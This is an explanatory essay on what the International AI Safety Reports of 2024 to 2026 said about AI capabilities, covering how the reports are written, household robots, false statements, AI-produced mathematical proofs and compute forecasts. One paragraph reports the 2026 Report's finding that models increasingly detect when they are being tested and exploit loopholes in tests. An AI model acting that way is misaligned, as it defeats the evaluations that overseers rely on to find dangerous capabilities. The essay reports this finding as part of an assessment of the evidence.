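# What the International AI Safety Reports said about AI capabilities and their trajectory, 2024 to 2026

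## The report series and how it judges capabilities

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired it from the start. The reports review research for policymakers on what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how developers might manage those risks. Every main edition covers capabilities before risks. Four publications between May 2024 and February 2026 assessed what AI could do and how fast it might advance, so readers can follow a single judgment from one to the next and compare it with what happened.

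### From Bletchley to the 2026 Report

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the project at the summit, according to The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. It was then called the State of the Science report, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Its name has changed twice since, which can make the early documents hard to find.

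Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), or the Interim Report, came out six months after the Bletchley summit, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, was Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). AI then advanced so quickly that the team issued two short updates before the next full edition. The First Key Update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) is a national copy of it. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and has little bearing on capabilities. The second full edition, the 2026 Report, is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

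| Publication | Date | Contributing experts | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | – | none |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | – | none |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | India, February 2026 |

No further edition or update appears to have followed by early December 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a report that a separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released on 1 July 2026. That report is easy to mistake for part of this series, and Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with Maria Ressa. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and its remit covers human rights, culture and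 the economy as well as the science.

### Who decides the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February, sets out the principles and procedures for the reports. The Chair has the final say over a report's scope, the membership of its writing group and its content, including the wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country present at Bletchley could nominate a member, as could the UN, the European Union and later the OECD. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's member did in 2024.

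A UK government press release named the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as one inspiration for these principles. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the panel for the 2026 Report "provided technical feedback only", according to the report's title pages. The British government, however, commissioned the series, and it pays for and staffs part of the operation. The secretariat is split between the government's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal.

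A small group wrote each report, and the other experts in the headline count had the chance to criticise it. A sentence in one of these reports therefore has weaker backing than a statement signed by a hundred people. Of the 75 contributors to the 2024 Interim Report, 16 formed the writing group, and most of the others sat on the government-nominated panel or served as senior advisers. The 2026 Report had a writing team of a little over 30. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government (the 2024 version leaves out "necessarily").

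The 2026 Report's writing group included people with different views, among them Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI, and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has written at length on how AI might speed up its own development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate", but the published text does not show which comments those were.

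The United States dropped out of the panel and is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 Report. Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. In July 2025, the panel list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still had an American member, Abby Warren, also of the Department of Commerce. The Second Key Update in November still gave the number of countries as 30.

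Bengio confirmed at publication that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to endorse the final version. Nobody has given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. The government may have objected to something in the text, or its decision may be part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The effect on the capability chapters was probably small, because the panel only advises, the writers had already received the American comments, and many of the writers and reviewers work in the United States.

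### Rules of evidence

The reports synthesise existing research and include no new tests. Because AI research moves faster than journals do, the reports can use sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided they are of high quality. The Interim Report says a high-quality source should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss possible objections in good faith, describe its methods and highlight their limitations. It should also have been influential in the scientific community.

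The last criterion, influence, is hard to reconcile with the others. Research takes time to become influential, and in this field the newest results are often the most important and the least scrutinized. In practice, the reports used a good deal of very recent material, including what AI companies had published about their own models. They probably could not have described the most advanced systems otherwise, because often only the companies had access to them.

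The reports must also avoid policy recommendations. They must state where experts agree and, where experts disagree, present the disagreement and its reasons objectively. This is why so many of the capability judgments take the form "most experts agree that" or "researchers debate whether".

Each full edition also has a cut-off date for new evidence. Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the 2026 Report drew on evidence "published before December 2025". Both were published about two months later. OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model between the 2025 Report's cut-off and its publication, so Bengio added a Chair's note to the front of the report to cover them. Each judgment is therefore best dated by its report's cut-off rather than its publication. By December 2026, the evidence in the latest edition was at least a year old.

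After consultation, the 2026 Report narrowed its scope to what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped its predecessors' coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It still covers capabilities, and does so more specifically, with forecasts that its team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, and scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

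### The basic terms

The series defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones. A model can count as general-purpose even if all its uses are in one field. AlphaFold 3, for example, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, qualifies because biologists can use it for many purposes. The Interim Report uses the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept".

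A model is the mathematical core of an AI product, and a system is the model together with everything developers build around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that also includes a chat window, filters and connections to other software. The distinction matters for judging capabilities because a system can improve while its model stays the same. A model may complete tasks it couldn't before if developers give it a web browser, or a program that lets it keep notes and plan ahead.

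Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and learns to predict parts of it. For example, it might receive the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and have to predict the 501st. At first its predictions are random. After each mistake, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it, so that the next prediction tends to be a little better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on specialised chips. The Interim Report gives the example of Google's PaLM, which used 6,144 chips for 50 days. The 2026 Report describes pre-training runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

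Post-training is everything developers do to improve the model after that. They may train it further on examples from one field, such as radiology. They may also use reinforcement learning, which gives the model a positive signal for good outputs and a negative one for bad outputs. The signal can come from people who rate the answers or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. The Interim Report uses a narrower term, fine-tuning, for this stage. In 2024 post-training was the most labour-intensive part of training and relied on millions of pieces of human feedback. By 2026 artificially generated data had replaced some of that work.

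Inference is the use of the finished model, for example when a chatbot writes a trip itinerary that someone asked for. Unlike pre-training, which happens once for each model, inference happens every time anyone uses the model.

All of these stages need compute, or computing resources, which can mean either the chips or the number of calculations they perform. For training, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Notable models of 2010 took about 10¹⁵ FLOP on average to train. Inflection-2, which in 2023 was the largest model with a publicly reported figure, took 10²⁵, ten billion times as many.

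A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same questions. Using fixed questions is also a weakness, because they can end up in later models' training data.

### Why a capability is an inference

The Interim Report points out that the field has no widely accepted definition of "capability", and that a statement such as "the model can write computer programs" is not a plain observation. Researchers observe how a system behaves when given a particular prompt and particular tools. They then summarise many such observations from different contexts to form an impression of what the system is capable of.

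The impression can be too low because people sometimes discover better ways of using a model long after its release. For example, researchers found that the same language models solved more problems when the prompt told them to think step by step, so earlier tests without that instruction had underestimated them. The impression can also be too high. A model that answers a question correctly may fail when the wording or the setting changes, and a tester who tried only one version would miss the failure.

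These errors weaken claims that AI cannot do something more than claims that it can, even before the next model comes out. A single well-documented success shows that a system can do a task in at least some conditions, though not that it does so reliably. A failure shows much less, because a better prompt, more attempts or another tool might have produced a success.

The 2026 Report said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected before release. The 2024 discussion had attributed misleading tests mainly to testers' choices, such as using the wrong prompt or too few contexts. Adding more tests of the same sort does not obviously help if a model changes its behaviour because it detects signs of a test.

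### Descriptions, projections and ranges

The capability chapters contain three kinds of statement. It would be a mistake to grade them all by asking whether they came true.

Some claims describe the systems that existed at the time. The May 2024 report, for example, said most experts thought general-purpose AI could not perform useful household tasks through a robot. Such a claim should be judged by whether it was true when it was written. A robot that could already clean a kitchen in April 2024 would count against it, but one that first did so two years later would not. Some descriptions are still hard to check because they use words with no agreed threshold. The same list said AI could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas", and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a given result is entirely novel.

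Others are conditional projections. The best known, also from the Interim Report, is that if recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would have used 40 to 100 times more training compute than the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. Checking this means asking whether the trends continued and, if they did, whether the stated result follows. If the trends broke, the projection is untested rather than wrong. It is still reasonable to ask whether the condition was sensible, because the Interim Report chose which trends to extend, and a policymaker in a hurry will read "if recent trends continue" as a forecast.

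The remaining kind is the range of expert views. The 2024 report said that experts differed over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The 2026 report judged it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fall within such a range, so confirming that it did would tell us little. A range is more informative when it rules something out, attaches probabilities, or ties each possibility to a cause that readers can watch for. The 2026 report partly does the last of these by linking a slowdown to shortages of data or energy, and an acceleration to AI systems that begin to speed up AI research. Readers can look for both well before 2030.

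## What the 2024 report said AI could and could not do

Bengio's Interim Report (May 2024) lists in section 2.2 what "most experts agree" general-purpose AI could and could not do. It could assist programmers and write short computer programs, hold a fluent conversation over several turns, and solve textbook mathematics and science problems. It could not do useful robotic work such as household tasks, reliably avoid false statements, or develop entirely novel complex ideas.

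The lists give examples and are not exhaustive. The section cites individual studies for its details but no survey for "most experts agree", and that claim of consensus is the writing group's own assessment of the field.

Everything on the "can" list is still true, but the items now understate AI's abilities so much that they tell a reader very little. They were cautious even in 2024, when, according to the same section, Anthropic's Claude 3 approached the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The item about short programs is the most outdated. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and one of the company's mathematicians produced a proof that takes up 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. That is likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician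 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

The "cannot" list is more interesting, because a policymaker could have relied on it to decide what not to worry about yet.

### Skills and their limits

Experts often disagreed about whether an AI system could be said to have a given skill, so the 2024 report paired each skill with a limitation.

| Skill | Limitation | What the writers had in mind |
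|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Inconsistency | Models held a vast range of facts but missed subtle differences and could contradict themselves |
| Creativity | Hallucination | Models produced new text and images, and also invented citations and biographies |
| Common sense reasoning | Causality | Models worked through fairly complex problems, perhaps without identifying what caused what |
| Formal reasoning | Compositionality | Models did some mathematics and programming, but their design might limit how they combine steps |
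| Forecasting | Novel concepts | One system matched the combined forecasts of experts, but models seemed poor at forming new concepts |
| Simulation | Embodiment | 25 ChatGPT-powered characters ran a virtual town, but models could not effectively control a physical robot |

In some of the pairs, both items come from the same ability. A model that can write original sentences can also cite papers that don't exist. The items in other pairs, such as forecasting and novel concepts, are less clearly related.

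Compositional reasoning means chaining simple steps so that each uses the result of the one before. To find someone's maternal grandmother in a list of parents and children, for example, a model has to find the mother and then the mother's mother. The 2024 report cited theoretical work suggesting that the Transformer, the network design behind most general-purpose AI, has fundamental limits on arbitrary chains of this kind. The report said it was unclear how much these limits mattered in practice.

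These limits have turned out to matter less than one might have feared, because they mostly concern what a network can compute in a single pass. A model that writes out its intermediate steps gets another pass for each of them, and a model with tools can hand some steps to other software. The 17-million-line proof is a good test case. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a page that records checks of the proof, reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results, and that an independent checking program found no errors in them.

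The 2024 report also described "a general consensus" that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. This is in tension with the rest of the passage, which had just noted that the field often leaves "reasoning" poorly defined and that researchers dispute whether AI systems genuinely do it. The claim was fair as a rough summary of the models of early 2024, which still had significant gaps in basic common sense. It no longer holds as a general statement, because AI has since found mathematical arguments that had eluded people for more than 160 years. The 2026 Report's word "jagged", for systems that do some hard tasks well and fail at some easier ones, is more accurate than any single level.

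### Household robots

The 2024 report gave concrete reasons for its doubts about robots, and its description was sound for the spring of 2024. General-purpose models could plan a robot's actions in several steps and interpret instructions for it. A few experimental models, such as Google's RT-2-X, also generated the movements themselves, but this ability was "relatively rudimentary". One difficulty was a lack of data. Language models learn from text already on the internet, and there is no comparable store of records of physical movements, such as how a hand picks up a glass. Connecting the models to motor control systems was also hard.

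The 2025 Report did not change the earlier assessment of household robots. The 2026 Report gave reasoning about physical space as one example of the seemingly simple things that leading systems still got wrong.

The clearest success outside the lab so far is a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, which Google DeepMind described when it announced a new robotics model in November (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate. This is useful robotic work in any ordinary sense, so the 2024 claim no longer holds in its broad form. It is less clear that the robot is ready to work alone. At that success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would fail with about 40, and someone would have to deal with those.

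In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis came closer to what the 2024 writers had in mind by testing whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is far beyond "rudimentary", but a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, and a failure rate of about 40% is too high for a household robot.

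Neither result is about homes. On a production line, the same parts appear in much the same places all day, but every kitchen is different and people keep moving things. The best evidence I would rely on for household work is older.

The company Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though it acknowledged that the model still made mistakes. The 2024 report's statement about household tasks is therefore partly out of date. Robots can do some chores in some unfamiliar homes, but they have not been shown to do housework reliably.

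### False statements

The 2024 Report was right that AI could not reliably avoid false statements. Language models at the time commonly made up citations, biographies and facts. The 2025 Report treated made-up facts as a standard example of unreliability, and the 2026 Report still listed fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

Of the report's three claims about what AI could not do, this one is also the easiest to keep true. "Reliably" doesn't specify an error rate, so the claim holds as long as models sometimes make mistakes, and it would be true of people too. Measuring any change requires error rates on particular kinds of question.

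In the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged 7% or 8%.

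Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Voting rules are hard to get right because they vary by place and change between elections, and a wrong answer may be outdated rather than invented. These error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general. But voters need accurate information, and with one answer in seven wrong, the 2024 statement is still true.

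Mathematics offers a way around this problem. A program such as Lean rejects any step that does not follow logically, so a model that is often wrong can keep trying until it finds a correct proof. No such checker exists for most of what people ask chatbots, which is a large part of why AI could make so much progress on the last item of the "cannot" list and so little on this one.

### Entirely novel complex ideas

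The Interim Report listed AI as "not capable" of developing entirely novel complex ideas, but the text beneath the list was less firm. In its discussion of forecasting, the report said only that the ability to synthesise entirely new concepts "appears to be limited", and cited a single source. There was already some evidence against the list's claim, because in December 2023 Google DeepMind had published FunSearch, which used a language model to find new constructions in combinatorics. Those constructions were new, but the list's wording is too vague to tell whether they count. It would have been safer to say that AI could develop such ideas rarely, and only with a great deal of help.

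The 2025 Report said AI could not independently carry out research projects lasting several days. The 2026 Report said leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These questions are very hard, but they are made for school students to solve in a few hours, and the people who set them know the answers. In 2026, AI settled a series of questions whose answers nobody had known. In May it disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Its most famous results came between September and November.

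### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that does not compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The viscosity term smooths out differences in speed. The term (u·∇)u, which describes the flow carrying itself along, can sharpen them. The Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, asks in effect which of the two wins in three dimensions. Either a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or some flow "blows up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official wording accepts a blow-up under an outside force, provided the force is itself smooth.

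On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a blow-up can happen. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that equals about a century of work by a single agent.

Hours earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released closely related results. They proved blow-up under a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Alpöge and Buckmaster built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026).

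In a separate post, Tao (2026) explained the strategy. The construction starts with a solution and adds a small, localised ripple of much higher frequency. The slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, so that it dominates the motion before the blow-up, at the right time for the next step, which adds a still finer ripple, and so on. The ripples barely affect the slower flow, which keeps the construction under control. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with a force of limited smoothness, but Alpöge and Buckmaster did it with a smooth one. Tao noted that their arguments contained significant AI input and that events had forced them to release the work much earlier than planned.

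The dispute over credit is about those events. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says his prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. The answer matters for judging the AI as well as for the prize, because the agents did less of the thinking if they started from a promising approach that they or their operators had picked up from people.

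A stronger result followed on 20 November. Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. For Navier–Stokes, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that a true solution lies close to it. Tao called this approach one of the expected paths to the result.

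The Navier–Stokes proofs are extraordinary achievements, but they are only moderate evidence that AI can come up with novel ideas, because in each case where the strategy is public, human experts had already identified it as promising and the AI helped carry it out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and can be extended to almost all complex numbers s. It is easy to show that the function is zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), this gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the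 hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

AI reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with its generalisation to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

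Few people expected the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still predicted 2035 just before the announcement, and had predicted the 2040s as recently as July. Claude also underestimated the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, putting it at 0.05% and dismissing anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its main mistake was not considering that the proof might already exist.

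Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes who did what. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built an auxiliary function that vanishes many times at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at every point, there can be at most d/m points. The method uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

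Alpöge says he had the two of them on the way to combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered them to the right full-scale counterpart. They then looked at chains of theta lifts, which are operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Each lift stood in for one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over prime powers up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

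He works for the company that makes Claude, and his is the only account of the collaboration, but the proof does not depend on his word. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the library's statement of the hypothesis is correct, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished most of his own checks on the day of the announcement. In his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

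People lack a version they can read. Alpöge tried to turn the code into prose, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, is one of the most common tasks in computing. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and computer scientists have been looking for the lowest possible exponent since then. It cannot be below 2, because the result has n² entries. Decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible one to be 2.

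The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, as Maier reports in the newsletter *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI published a method that achieves this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. On 24 November, the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

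The November half is stronger evidence on the 2024 claim. One could conceivably find a faster method by trying an enormous number of candidates, but proving that none exists requires an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Many in the field were looking for a different answer.

### Whether solving is understanding

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a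 textbook. If companies rush out solutions to benchmark their models, the solutions may come without that insight or proper credit to earlier work.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), who signed the declaration, argued that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He pointed out that the problem has little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well enough. Its value lay in the ideas that people would develop while solving it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people understanding, so by their definition the Riemann hypothesis still has no proof.

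The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agrees with it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. In his reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups. Human mathematicians produced that proof over decades and thousands of pages, and none of them can fully absorb it alone.

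The evidence so far suggests that people do eventually come to understand AI proofs. Human experts have already unpacked the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). For the full hypothesis, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems two days after the announcement. The guide is far from a complete proof, since it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November. It is too early to say whether this work will produce something a graduate student can learn from, which is the medallists' reasonable standard.

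Who should get credit is also unsettled. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

The medallists make a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it does much less to support the 2024 claim, which was about what AI could do. A proof can contain new ideas before people have understood it, and if Alpöge's account is right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains several that came from Claude. The claim that AI cannot develop entirely novel complex ideas was defensible in May 2024, though too absolute. It is now false for mathematics, but the case against it is much weaker in fields where no program can check the answer.

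## The forecast of training compute for the end of 2026

The most precise prediction in the series is for the end of this month. In May 2024, Bengio's Interim Report projected that, if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, and would use that compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Bengio's 2025 Report put the growth in compute at roughly 100 times.

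Compute is an input to AI development, so even if the forecast came true, we might not learn much about what AI can do. The reports treated it as important because, for over a decade, models that used more compute had tended to be better.

### Where the numbers came from

The forecast extends yearly growth rates. The compute that developers used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. Three more years at that rate would multiply compute by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is within the range of 40 to 100.

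The Interim Report doesn't explain how it got the two ends of the range, but fourfold growth a year would account for the lower one. Over the roughly 2.7 years from spring 2024 to the end of 2026, compute growing at that rate would increase about 42 times. The upper end needs slightly faster growth, about 4.6 times a year for three years.

Efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of compute. Bengio put its growth at 1.5 to 3 times a year, a range that reflects differences between fields. In image classification, researchers cut the compute needed to reach a set score by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. In language modelling, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which implies annual growth of 2.8 times. Over 2.7 years, growth of 1.5 to 3 times a year compounds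 to between 3 and 19 times, close to the reported 3 to 20.

Multiplying the gain in training compute by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. The low ends of the two ranges give a 120-fold increase (40 × 3), and the high ends give a 2,000-fold increase (100 × 20). Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency, which is also harder to measure than training compute.

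Training data had grown about 2.5-fold a year. The first Transformer, in 2017, was trained on around two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and by 2023 the largest datasets held over three trillion. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, or weights, so if compute grew fourfold a year and data 2.5-fold, models grew about 1.6-fold. This figure is rough because the growth rates come from different samples of models, but it suggests that developers were using more of their extra compute to train on more data than to train larger models.

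Most of this growth in compute came from higher spending. Computation per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so spending had to roughly triple each year to make up the rest. Over three years, 64 times the compute would cost 25 to 30 times as much. The Interim Report estimated that large technology companies had the cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that going further would be harder to finance.

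### Scaling laws

Companies were willing to spend this much partly because of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to how well it predicts text. The usual measure is the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

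The 2025 Report illustrates scaling laws with a chart from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Their formula for the loss L is

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

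The DeepMind team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The forecast's growth rate would provide 64 times as much compute after three years. If a developer used it to make both the model and the dataset eight times larger, the last two terms would fall to 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss to 1.82.

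So 64 times the compute lowers the loss by about 6%, which is nearly half of the loss that scaling can remove. Policymakers can't tell from either figure what the larger model could do that the smaller one couldn't.

The reports describe scaling laws as regularities that researchers have observed, with no mathematical guarantee that they will continue beyond the range of the data. That range is very wide. According to Bengio, the laws had held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. Some of the formulas rest on limited data, though, and other researchers have since fitted different constants to the results behind the formula above. When the 2025 Report came out, many news stories said that scaling had stopped working. The Report responded that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown.

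### Whether new skills appear suddenly

A lower loss means better prediction on average, over all kinds of text, but it is much harder to predict which skills will come with it. The reports give the example of adding large numbers, which small language models could not do but models above a certain size could do accurately when prompted to work step by step. Some researchers call such abilities "emergent". If they arrive without warning, a compute forecast is a poor guide to danger, because a developer might train a somewhat larger model and find that it has a harmful new skill.

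Others argue that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose each answer on an addition test has ten digits and is marked correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, will score about 11%. At 90% per digit it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. Scoring digit by digit would have shown that the underlying skill was improving steadily.

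This explanation is convincing for sums and similar tasks, but it doesn't fully remove the practical problem. People who use a calculator or write computer programs want the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. To forecast that score, someone would have to know in advance which smoother measure to track.

The Interim Report called it an open question whether anyone would be able to predict a new model's capabilities, and how far ahead. The 2025 Report differed slightly in noting some progress on prediction, and it said part of the dispute is over the meaning of "emergent". Some researchers call an ability emergent only if it appears suddenly or unpredictably, while others use the term for any ability that comes with scale and that nobody deliberately built in.

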